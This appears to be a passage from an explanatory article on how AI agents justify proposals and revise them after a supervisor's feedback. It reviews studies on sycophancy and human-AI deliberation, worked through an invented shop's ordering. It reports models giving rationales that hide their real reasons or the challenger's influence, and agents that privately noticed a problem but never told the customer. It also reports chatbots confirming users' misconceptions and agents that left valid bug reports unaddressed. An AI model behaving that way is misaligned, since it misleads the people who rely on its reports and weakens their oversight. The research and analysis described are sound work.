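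Participants also trusted answers too readily when they found the trace helpful. They judged 87 percent of those answers correct, although only half of all the answers were, and their judgements were right 56 percent of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36 percent of the answers and were right 67 percent of the time. A muddled trace often accompanied a wrong answer, so confusion helped participants spot errors.

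How much faithfulness matters depends on how the supervisor uses the rationale. To judge whether this week's order is sensible, she can compare the stated facts with the stock records and the calendar. A statement that 140 units are on the way is worth checking regardless of how the agent chose the order quantity.

The accuracy of the rationale matters more when the manager gives feedback. Suppose the agent says it ordered 120 because demand is rising, but it actually copied the last figure in its history. The manager explains that the rise came from a promotion. The agent may lower this order because she objected, then copy the last figure again on Monday, because the reason she corrected had no influence on the order.

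The builder can test whether a rationale gives the agent's actual reason by changing the fact it cites and running the agent again. If the agent says it ordered 120 because of two high weeks, and it still orders 120 when those weeks show 70, the high weeks weren't the reason. The test should be repeated several times, because a model's output can vary between runs. The software could run these tests before deployment, or before a large order goes to the supervisor.

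### A convincing account of random sales

A rationale can also mislead even when every figure in it is correct. That happened in the run where demand reached 145 by chance. According to Baek and colleagues, the model described demand of 122, 121 and 145 in the last three periods as an upward trend and concluded that average demand had moved from about 100 to 130 or more.

A supervisor who checked the three figures would have found them accurate. But the conclusion drawn from them was wrong, because demand still averaged 100, with a standard deviation of 25.

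The argument has some basis, because the three periods average 129, and any given three consecutive periods have only about a 2 percent chance of averaging that high. But a 50-period season contains 48 such stretches, so about one of them can be expected to be that high. An agent that searches for a new trend every period will probably find one eventually and be able to describe it fluently.

Much later, after demand had stayed between 102 and 107 for five periods, the model recorded that a stable period had followed the earlier volatility. This stability was due to chance as well. A supervisor who read these accounts one at a time would have thought the agent was following its market closely.

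### What makes a rationale checkable

A better rationale for the order after the high period would make its weak step easy to find. Assume the agent is ordering for the invented shop with one-week deliveries, where demand has the same average and spread. It could write:

"We sold 122, 121 and 145 units in the last three weeks, after averaging about 100 a week. For this order, I assumed that weekly demand has risen to 130. If the higher sales were due to chance, the order is 60 units too large. I suggest returning to 100 if sales average below 115 over the next two weeks."

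The rationale begins with the data used, so the supervisor can look them up. The success of retrieved passages in *To Believe or Not To Believe* supports this. The data should come straight from the records, since the supervisor would also have to check a model's paraphrase.

The next sentence states the assumption that would change the order most if it were wrong, here by 60 units. A full rationale might also mention the price, the delivery time and the season, but if none of them would change the order by more than five units, they only take up the supervisor's attention. The blue path in the maze experiment similarly showed people where to look. An agent can't mark its own mistakes this way, because it doesn't know which they are, but it can calculate which assumption has the largest effect.

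The rationale then gives the alternative explanation that the agent rejected, which is chance variation, and says what the order would be if that were true. The evidence that this helps is mixed. The result for arguments for and against in Palod and colleagues' experiment is consistent with it helping. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which the AI also explained its second choice when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Doubting a proposal is easier than finding a better one, so the rationale should include the order quantity for the alternative.

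In both experiments, participants rated explanations that covered two answers or two sides as less helpful than one-sided ones. A company that chooses its format by user ratings could therefore end up with the one-sided format, which is more persuasive.

A confidence score is shorter than a written rationale, but it can't replace one. On the LSAT questions in Cohen and colleagues' study, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The supervisor also can't tell from a score which fact to look up.

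In the last sentence, the agent states what would change its decision. With a threshold of 115, it would reach the right conclusion about four times in five, whether average demand had stayed at 100 or risen to 130. In the actual run, the next two periods averaged 102, so the agent would have dropped its theory. None of these experiments tested such a statement, and one-off questions would leave no later decision for it to change.

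## Does the agent revise for the right reasons?

After reading the rationale, the supervisor may object, and the agent has to decide whether to change its proposal. In the invented shop, she was right to object to an order of 30 units when the carrier had lost a shipment, and an agent that never gives in will let the shop run out of stock. She was wrong to object to the same order when she had mistaken one high week for a lasting rise in demand, and an agent that always gives in will overstock the shop.

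The proposal can be right or wrong, and so can the feedback, which gives four cases:

| Proposal | Sound feedback | Unsound feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The supervisor confirms it and the agent keeps it | The agent should keep it |
| Wrong | The agent should adopt the correction | The agent should look for the real error |

An agent capitulates when it gives up a correct proposal because the supervisor objected without new evidence, and it misses a correction when it keeps a wrong proposal despite a sound correction. We can't tell which of these mistakes an agent tends to make from the share of answers it changes.

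### What revision adds to accuracy

A simple model shows how the cases add up. Both the model and the values below are illustrative.

net gain in accuracy = (1 − q) · h · u − q · m · c

Here q is the share of the agent's first proposals that are right. When a proposal is wrong, the supervisor gives the right correction with probability h, and the agent adopts it with probability u. When a proposal is right, the supervisor objects with probability m, and the agent gives in with probability c.

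With h = 0.5, u = 0.9, m = 0.1 and c = 0.6, an agent that starts out right 80 percent of the time gains 4.2 points of accuracy, because sound corrections repair 9 proposals in a hundred and capitulation spoils 4.8. An agent that starts out right 95 percent of the time loses about 3.5 points, because corrections repair only about 2 in a hundred and capitulation spoils nearly 6. The gains and losses cancel when the agent starts out right about 88 percent of the time. The supervisor and the agent behave the same way in each case, but a more accurate agent has fewer wrong proposals to repair and more right ones to spoil.

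At q = 0.80, this agent changes 13.8 percent of its proposals. Another agent could change the same share by accepting only 60 percent of sound corrections but 97.5 percent of unsound ones, and its accuracy would fall by 1.8 points.

The same numbers also show how much weight the agent should give an objection. At q = 0.80, the supervisor correctly fixes 10 proposals in a hundred and wrongly challenges 8, so an objection is more likely to be right than wrong, and an agent that always gave in would gain 2 points. At q = 0.95, only about one objection in five is right, and an agent that always gave in would lose 7 points. Always giving in can therefore improve a weak model's results but worsen those of a more accurate successor.

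The model counts every error equally, although ordering five units too many costs much less than filling the storeroom for a month. It also takes h and m as given, so it doesn't show how sound supervisors' corrections are in practice.

### Can agents tell a good objection from a bad one?

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated, then challenged their answers in different ways and compared the results with a single unchallenged answer. The models made one-off judgments and did not act on them. They included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, and are much less capable than those now in use.

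The models changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers when the user wrote "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer". They changed 15 to 34 percent when the user said the answer was wrong and asserted the opposite, and average accuracy fell from about 60 to 54 percent.

Jittham takes the fall in accuracy as proof that the models were agreeing harmfully rather than correcting themselves, but reversing answers at random would also have lowered accuracy. The user contradicted every answer, right or wrong, so the objection didn't indicate which answers were wrong. A model that starts at 60 percent accuracy has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and reversing a random quarter of its answers would lower its accuracy by about 5 points, which is close to the measured loss. Jittham also reports that 19 percent of all answers went from right to wrong and 6 percent from wrong to right.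 That would be a loss of 13 points, so at least one set of figures must be mistaken. On either set, the models did no better than chance at choosing which answers to give up.

Reconsidering made the models somewhat less accurate even when nobody disagreed with their answers. When Jittham had them list three reasons for their answer and three against it before deciding again, accuracy averaged 57 percent.

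*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives a better idea of how much the content of feedback matters, although the reviewer was an AI judge. After one round of revision:

| Feedback | Followed the instructions | Solved the maths problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 88% |
| "Revise", with no reason | 87% | 69% |
| Uninformed judge | 70% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 86% |

When told to revise without being given a reason, the agent made many correct maths solutions wrong. An uninformed judge did most harm on instruction-following. The informed judge improved instruction-following but slightly lowered accuracy on the maths, where 88 percent of solutions were already correct.

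Models can also change their answers too rarely. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it. But they also gave contrary advice much more weight than supporting advice.

To see what the right weight would be, suppose a model is 80 percent sure of one of two answers, and an independent adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule gives

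new confidence = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

Because the adviser disagreed, the model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to about 90 percent. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models departed from this rule in kind as well as in degree, so they aren't simply too stubborn or too compliant.

How a model handles a disputed answer also doesn't predict what it will do when someone pushes it to take an action. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) put seven models under the same kinds of pressure when they were answering questions and when they were acting as agents. Five never broke the verification policy they had to follow as agents, including some that readily abandoned correct answers. A company therefore has to test an agent on the specific action the company cares about.

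### An opinion with no evidence

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested current models in a setting close to one round of the collaborative mode. The agent played a senior associate on an audit team and estimated how much a client should set aside for items such as unpaid invoices. In one case, the client's management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. After the agent gave its estimate, someone told it that the figure was too high or too low, offered no further information, and asked it to reconsider. The agent had no tools, and nobody acted on the result.

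The experiment used twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting, with 9,050 second answers in total. These are the shares of estimates that changed in five of them:

| Model | Asked only to confirm | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | Client's CFO: "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 11% | 44% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
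| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25% | 94% | 100% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The unexplained opinion of the partner, who runs the audit, significantly changed the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its estimate by an average of 20 percent of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's, which would be $220,000 in the case above. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 moved their estimates almost only towards the higher, more cautious figure.

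This behaviour has some justification, since a partner has experience and may have reasons she didn't give. The agents were also more sceptical of the client's chief financial officer, who had an interest in a low figure, while a reviewer from another firm, with no such interest, moved the estimates about as much as a colleague did. This looks more like weighing a source's credibility than obeying a boss. But Sonnet's estimates moved a long way in whichever direction the partner suggested, although neither message contained any facts about the account. The cases have no correct answer, so Wang can measure how far the estimates moved but not whether they became less accurate.

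The written rationales would make this hard to notice. An agent that changed its estimate usually derived the new figure from the case materials and mentioned the challenger in only a minority of cases. Someone who read only the final rationale would see a calculation that supported the challenger's view and might take it for an independent second opinion.

### Bad advice in the first instruction

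An agent can also go wrong because its supervisor suggested an answer before the agent proposed anything. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from six existing tests and added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each, such as "I think the issue is in" followed by the wrong file. The suggestion didn't change what counted as a correct result, and the agent was free to ignore it. Most of these tasks are closer to autonomous-with-guidance mode than to a loop in which the agent waits for consent.

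The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixes to real software projects:

| Model | Terminal-Bench | With bad advice | SWE-bench Verified | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4 | 36.0 | 77.2 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5 | 44.9 | 78.0 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4 | 53.9 | 79.8 | 71.4 |
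| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9 | 61.7 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5 | 58.0 | 80.5 | 64.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop in the study, a relative loss of 46.7 percent on Terminal-Bench. Ranking the models by these drops is risky because, on Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model received suggestions it had generated itself, while Claude and GPT-5.5 received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The only score that rose was Gemini 3.7 Flash's on SWE-bench Pro, a harder software test, from 61.5 to 63 percent.

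In the customer service tasks, the agent talked to a simulated customer who had a mistaken idea, such as that upgrading to business class would solve the problem. The customer was instructed to accept the agent's guidance if the agent disagreed, but scores still fell by 11 to 37 percent. Wu and colleagues found disagreement in the agents' private reasoning in 92 percent of conversations on average. In 23 to 34 percent of the conversations where a Gemini model had noticed the problem, it never told the customer. A supervisor in the customer's position would think the agent agreed with her and would miss an objection she needed to hear.

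Wu and colleagues also warned the agents about misleading suggestions. On Terminal-Bench, the warning cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative loss from 46.7 to 18.3 percent, but on SWE-bench Verified it made no difference for that model. Since every added suggestion was bad, the experiment can't show whether a warned agent would also reject good ones.

### Why agents give in

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, and many researchers attribute it to training on human approval. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the first model so that its answers score well. If people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is true, the model learns to agree.

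The early papers on sycophancy supported this account. According to *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026), Perez and colleagues identified sycophancy in language models, and Sharma and colleagues then showed that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers to truthful ones. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it agreed with them too much.

The newer results suggest that approval is only part of the explanation. Wang's agents changed their estimates less when the challenger added a hint of promotion or a job offer, and they often reported the job offer as a threat to their independence. If they revised only to win the speaker's approval, they should have given in to the client as readily as to the partner. Their training may also have taught them auditors' rules about clients but given them less clear guidance about colleagues.

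In XYEval, an AI judge sorted the cases in which agents followed the bad advice. In 54 to 89 percent of them, depending on the model, the agent accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. Agents appealed to the user's authority in at most 10 percent. Many of these failures look more like carelessness than deference, so training a model to care less about approval wouldn't necessarily make it check details such as file names.

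A model may also have learned that people mostly object when something is wrong. That inference would often be reasonable, but it is a bad one when the agent is right 95 percent of the time.

### Writing claims down before the reply

The most thoroughly tested remedy comes from Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*. Before the agent reads the supervisor's reply, it privately writes down the claims its work rests on, how confident it is in each, and what supports them. The shop's agent might write:

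| Claim | Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units on hand | 0.99 | This morning's count |
| 140 units on the way | 0.70 | Supplier's confirmation, not checked with the carrier |
| Demand averages 100 a week | 0.85 | Sales over the last 20 weeks |

The agent works out which claims the reply concerns and leaves the others alone. If a claim is strong (a confidence of at least 0.5) and the reply is vague, the agent keeps its work and asks what is wrong. If the claim is strong and the reply is specific, the agent checks the point and revises only if it finds an error. If the claim is weak, the agent fixes it when the reply is specific, but asks a question when the reply is vague and could refer to several weak claims.

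If a supervisor told this agent "The carrier lost 100 units," it would turn to the second line of its record, but if the supervisor said only "That looks too low," it would ask why.

Bui tested five Gemini models on 20 reports and calculations, of which 15 were correct and received a mistaken complaint, and 5 were flawed and received a valid one. Across the models, that makes 75 mistaken complaints and 25 valid ones:

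| Method | Correct work spoiled | Flawed work fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% | 96% |
| Record written after the complaint | 45.3% | 96% |
| Record written before the complaint | 12.0% | 92% |

The timing of the record matters a great deal. Bui's explanation is that an agent that has already read the complaint writes a weaker record that agrees with it. The loss was small, since the fall from 96 to 92 percent is a single missed correction. If these rates replace u and c in the illustrative model, an agent that is right 95 percent of the time goes from losing 2.8 points through revision to gaining 1.2.

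However, the benefit depends on the model. The most capable one, Gemini 4.0 Argon, made none of its 15 correct drafts incorrect when it had no record, and made one incorrect when it had a record.

In another test, agents submitted tested code, and a reviewer challenged one requirement without knowing whether the code met it. Hidden tests then checked whether it did. When Bui's counts for the four smaller Gemini models are added together, the share of mistaken complaints that led the agent to break working code fell from 14 to 7 percent with the record. But the share of valid bug reports after which the agent edited nothing rose from 26 to 44 percent. An edit doesn't always fix a bug, so the gap in successful repairs may be smaller, but this rise is a much larger loss of openness than the reports suggested.

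The record may work partly by making the agent less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. Kumaran and colleagues found that models become more confident in an answer because they chose it, and a list of earlier commitments could strengthen that effect. In Bui's reports test, nearly all the correct drafts also stayed correct when the record had confidence scores but no evidence. The scores may therefore matter more than the evidence, which is a problem when an agent is confident in a wrong answer. Bui saw this in financial calculations, where smaller models kept wrong first answers after a helpful hint.

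The method also needs an extra model call every turn. To reduce this overhead, Bui had the agent write the full record only when a quick estimate of its confidence was below 0.9, which used 85 percent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) on records. With this approach, in coding sessions with mixed feedback, Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 74 percent of valid reports, up from 52 percent, but Gemini 3.6 Flash fixed none, down from 50 percent.

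All of these tests used simulated users and models from one company. Bui also noticed that a mistaken complaint sometimes appeared in a later record as if the agent had verified it.

### Asking for evidence

Wang proposes something simpler, telling the agent to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, not a reason to revise. He didn't test this, but Bui tested a very similar instruction to stand firm unless the reply contained new evidence.

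The instruction worked surprisingly well. When the four smaller models each handled the same 15 correct drafts, they spoiled 35 of the 60 without help, 4 with the instruction and none with the full record. In the code review settled by hidden tests, the instruction reduced breakages to 8 percent, almost as far as the record did, and agents left only 29 percent of valid bug reports without an edit.

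The general instruction to stand firm did worse while work was still in progress. In a small test in which users mostly reported real bugs in unfinished code, Gemini 3.5 Flash left 6 of 11 valid reports without an edit when given the instruction, but responded to every one when given the full record or no help. An agent halfway through a job has little verified work to defend, and the instruction doesn't specify which parts are finished.

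More insistent instructions mostly reduce one error while increasing the other. On a set of exam questions where half the hints were valid, Bui found that telling a model more firmly not to change its answer made it reject more valid hints as well as more mistaken ones. The full record achieved the best balance or tied for it, but it beat the simple instruction to stand firm by at most three percentage points.

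Asking for evidence also helps the agent avoid counting the same fact twice. When the shop's supervisor says demand has risen to 130, the agent can ask what she bases that on. If she points to last week's sales, which the agent has already taken into account, her objection adds nothing new. If she says a hotel has placed a standing order for 30 units a week, the agent has learned something and should revise.

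Even good evidence has to be given to the agent in a form it can use. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested different forms of feedback in 50 text-based games, where an automatic checker rejected invalid moves. Compared with a raw error message, telling the agent where the fault was, what value was found there and which alternatives were allowed raised the share of games won by 44 percentage points for one small model and 42 for another. Most of the gain came from listing the alternatives, and plain prose worked about as well as a structured format. If a supervisor rejects an order for 130 units, "The supplier only sells in boxes of 50, so choose 100 or 150" should therefore work better than "130 isn't allowed".

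An agent that resists user feedback can lose useful information, because people know things that models miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that revisions made with a user's feedback were consistently better than those made without it.

### Checking the claim

An agent can settle some objections by running tests, without having to decide whom to believe. In one part of XYEval, Wu and colleagues told the agents to always follow the misleading suggestion, and the agents still solved between 50 and 61 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. They could run the project's tests, see that the suggested fix had failed, and try something else.

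The shop has no such test for an order. It can look up past sales now, but it won't know next week's demand until next week. In the meantime, the agent can look for an observation that would distinguish between the two explanations. Marozzo and Liò built a troubleshooting agent that works this way. It treats a user's diagnosis as one hypothesis among several and asks questions to tell them apart. It changes its own diagnosis only if it can cite something the user reported and the change passes a separate check.

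In their example, a water pump sometimes fails to start, and possible causes include a faulty pressure switch and a worn starting capacitor. The agent could ask whether the motor hums or stays silent when this happens. A hum would count against the switch, because it means power is reaching the motor, but it wouldn't prove the capacitor is to blame. If the user doesn't know, the agent leaves its estimates unchanged.

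The shop's agent could ask whether the high week came from one large purchase or from many customers. One large purchase would make a lasting rise less likely. If nobody knows, a single week of 130 is still weak evidence. Suppose the agent had put the chance of a lasting rise to 130 at 20 percent before that week. With weekly demand varying by 25 units around its average, sales of 130 are about twice as likely if the average is 130 as if it is 100:

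new chance of a rise = (0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.33

The agent should therefore stay close to its original order and look again next week.

### Logging the exchange

Wang recommends logging every challenge and override, because the final rationale may not mention the person who prompted the change. A log doesn't stop an agent from capitulating, and none of these studies measured its effect on later decisions. But logging takes little effort, and it helps keep a person's opinion from later being mistaken for a fact.

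If the agent gives in and orders 90 units, a rationale that reads "weekly demand is now about 130" would mislead whoever reads it next, including the agent. A better entry would be "I first proposed 30 units. The supervisor said demand had risen to 130, based on last week's sales. I found no other evidence and changed the order to 90 at her request."

After a season of such entries, the shop could compare the agent's first proposals and the supervisor's objections with what customers bought. It could then estimate how often the proposals were right, how often the objections were sound, and how often the agent gave up a correct order.

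## Does discussing a proposal with the agent improve the decision?

Discussion can make the final decision worse even if the agent revises well, because the supervisor may also change her mind. She may drop a sound objection after reading the agent's reply, or the two may talk each other into the same mistake. To find out whether discussion helps, researchers have to compare the decisions people reach with and without it.

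### Arguing about an applicant

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether a US university would admit an applicant to graduate school. Each invented profile included grades, test scores, home country and the strength of the recommendation letters. A simple statistical model made the AI's prediction, and GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, handled the conversation.

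Before seeing the AI's view, the participant set a slider for each attribute to show how far it raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The AI then showed its own figures for the same attributes. It pointed out differences of about 15 percentage points or more and asked the participant for reasons. Suppose the participant thought that the applicant's grades lowered the chances by 5 points, while the AI had them raising the chances by 13. The participant might argue that the grades are poor for someone from an easy college. GPT-3.5 scored the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, evidence and logic, and the software calculated a new figure for the AI:

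new AI view = [(1 − U) × AI's view + S × person's view] / (1 − U + S)

Here U is the statistical model's uncertainty and S is the strength of the argument, both between 0 and 1. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the two views count equally and the AI moves from +13 to +4. A weaker argument, with S at 0.2, moves it only to +8.5.

A rule like this is much easier to inspect than a language model that decides how far to move. But it moves the AI towards the person's position whenever their argument scores above zero, and even a completely certain AI moves halfway if the argument has a perfect score. The formula doesn't check whether the argument is true, so a well-phrased mistake can count for more than a clumsy but correct objection.

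The experiment had 153 participants, all of whom had been admitted to a US graduate program, and each judged four applicants. Forty-eight discussed each applicant with the AI. Another 51 made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and its figures for each attribute, and then gave a final answer without discussion. The remaining 54 worked alone. The statistical model was right on 80 percent of the profiles held back for testing, but Ma and colleagues deliberately picked hard cases for the experiment, and the model was right on only half of those.

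| | Discussion | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 32% | 29% |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

The small difference in rejecting correct predictions could easily be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. People working alone took 23 seconds per decision. People who discussed the cases also tended to do better than those working alone, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

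The discussion group's gain over the explanation group came from the applicants the AI had misjudged. Participants who discussed a case mostly stuck to their own view, with a median weight on the AI's advice of 0.085, compared with 0.538 in the explanation group. Ignoring an AI that is right half the time does little harm. If each group had behaved as it did here with an AI that was right 80 percent of the time, the discussion group would have made the right decision in 65 percent of cases and the explanation group in 64 percent, both much worse than the AI alone. With an AI that was right more than about 86 percent of the time, the explanation group would have done better than the discussion group. People might treat a better AI differently, though, and Ma and colleagues say they don't know whether their results would hold with one.

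Discussion added about 200 seconds to each decision and led to roughly one more right answer per 14 decisions. That is about 45 minutes per extra right answer, or $45 if the supervisor's time costs $60 an hour. Spending $45 would be worthwhile to catch an error like the shop's lost shipment, which cost $250, but not to correct an order that was a few blazers too large.

The discussions did reveal real faults in the AI. It added 11 points to an applicant's chances for being from the US and subtracted 4 for being from Asia, and 15 of the 48 participants noticed such bias. The participants also trusted the AI less than the explanation group did (4.5 versus 5.5 on a seven-point scale), which seems reasonable given how often it was wrong.

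It's much less clear whether the AI's revisions contributed anything, because the discussion group could also get facts that the explanation group never saw, such as how an applicant's grades compared with everyone else's. Ma and colleagues measured the accuracy of the participants' final answers but not of the AI's revised predictions. Thirteen participants were unsure how or why the AI had changed its view, and 11 thought it changed too much. One couldn't tell whether the AI had changed its view because of what he said or "because it was programmed to do so". Both were true, since it was programmed with a formula that revised its view in response to what he said.

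Ma and colleagues call the study exploratory. The participant made every final decision, so the study tested advisory mode with an AI that could revise its advice. Nobody in the study carried out an action.

### Editing the plan or checking the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested something closer to supervising an agent. Its 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. Some participants could only edit the plan, some could only supervise the steps, some could do both, and the rest neither.

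Participants who supervised the steps saw each action before the agent carried it out. They could approve it, replace it, or comment on it. If they commented, the agent proposed a new action for the same step. The other participants could at most correct the plan before the agent carried it out on its own.

The table gives the percentage of correct results:

| Task | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
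|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Alarm setting (correct plan) | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |

The averages did not differ significantly, but there were large differences between tasks. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, although the agent could take only one action per step. Most participants who could edit the plan did not split that step. Those who could only supervise the steps could not add the missing transaction, even if they noticed it.

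For the alarms, the agent's plan was already correct, and participants made it worse. On a five-point scale, average plan quality fell from 5 to 4.3 among those who edited only the plan and to 4.8 among those who also supervised the steps. The share of correct results also fell. Plan quality declined in all three tasks that began with a correct plan. An agent that is usually right therefore needs safeguards against unnecessary edits as well as against its own tendency to give in to users.

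For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent then often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervising the steps raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent, which still left more than three quarters of participants with a wrong result. Across the study, the agent failed in about a third of the 717 cases where it had a top-rated plan. A manager who approves a sensible plan for the season therefore still has to check the individual orders.

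Participants had trouble telling which plans needed their attention. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted each of the three flawed ones. Getting involved didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the agent in the final questionnaire, but it increased their workload and made them less confident.

Participants replaced the agent's action 445 times, but commented on an action before it was carried out only 91 times. They commented another 163 times after seeing the result. Choosing an action from a list and filling in the details may have been easier than explaining the mistake. Replacing the action works well in a one-off task, but in weekly ordering the agent still lacks the reason it needs for the next proposal.

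The experiment by He and colleagues doesn't separate the results of comments from those of overrides. It shows what happens when people can intervene, but not how much of the benefit came from the agent's revisions.

### Who speaks first

In a loop of proposal, feedback and revision, the agent normally gives its view first. The supervisor could instead decide on an order before opening the proposal. There is some evidence on whether this helps.

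*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 70 US doctors using a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, gave the AI the case and their answers, and then kept or revised those answers. The AI could list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, criticise both views, and discuss the case further. As in Ma's experiment, the doctor always had the final say and no case affected the next.

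Doctors averaged 75 percent on the cases without AI, 82 percent when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85 percent when they saw it before answering. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the analysis first, a significant difference. The AI alone scored between 87 and 90 percent, depending on which reported figure is used. Consulting the AI clearly helped the doctors, but there is no sign that doctors and AI together did better than the AI alone.

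When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The trial also doesn't show how much the conversation mattered. Of the 43 doctors who answered first, 14 wrote nothing to the AI beyond the case and their answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading its reply. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same cases found that ordinary GPT-4 gave doctors no significant benefit. That's plausible, but more of the doctors in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time (32 percent, compared with 8 percent in this one).

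Some exchanges worked as intended. In one case, the AI claimed the patient had a fever. The doctor pointed out that the case description didn't mention one, and the AI accepted the correction because the recorded temperature of 99.6 °F was below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F.

The AI also shifted towards the doctors in a less welcome way. Its instructions told it to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but in the transcripts it sometimes appeared not to. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list of five possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3 percent of cases when it had not seen the doctor's answers, and in 48 percent when it had. Complete overlap on the recommended next steps rose from 24 to 52 percent.

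The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the sample is small, but the difference is hard to dismiss. It doesn't mean that the AI's answers got worse. A doctor may have thought of a diagnosis that the AI would have missed. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) covers models from five developers and reanalyses data from this trial. It describes clinician input both improving and worsening the AI's recommendations.

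An agent that adopts its supervisor's opinion is less useful as a check on her judgment. Suppose the supervisor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time and the agent 80 percent, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right about 90 percent of the time. If the agent instead copies her answer half the time, they agree more often but are right only 78 percent of the time when they do. The agent also contradicts only 40 percent of her mistakes, down from 80 percent.

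The software can prevent this more reliably than an instruction can, by giving the model the case alone, saving its answer, and only then showing it the doctor's answer. In the shop, the agent would have to submit its proposal before receiving the manager's number.

The AI's opinion can also sway the human. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's ideas are more persuasive when the doctor hasn't yet formed a view. This may have helped in their trial, because the AI was better than the doctors on these cases, but a weaker AI could do harm in the same way. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) likewise reports substantial gains in accuracy whether physicians consulted the AI after reaching a diagnosis or while still reasoning. Neither study gives a strong reason to require one order over the other.

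If the manager writes down her own number first, she gets an independent view with little effort, but she can't rely on it to protect her from a bad proposal. Ma's explanation group also had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction, and still ended up agreeing with the AI in 65 percent of the cases it got wrong.

### When the agent agrees with a mistake

A discussion can also go badly because nobody disagrees. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with little experience of machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs. Each program trained a predictive model and contained four planted errors, such as failing to shuffle the data before splitting it. The students used a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. The students made all the changes to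 the code, so this was advisory mode.

When students voiced a misconception, they went on to rely on unhelpful advice 47 percent of the time with the agreeable chatbot and 3 percent of the time with the corrective one. Students using the agreeable chatbot also corrected fewer of their misconceptions, and their programs performed significantly worse. Yet students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent said they noticed no difference.

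A separate model was given the planted errors, compared the student's messages with them, and passed any misconception it found to the corrective chatbot. The other chatbot received the same information, so the comparison is fair, but the 3 percent figure shows what is possible when the system already has the answer. Most agents lack this help. The shop's agent isn't told whether demand has really risen, so it can't correct the manager with the same confidence.

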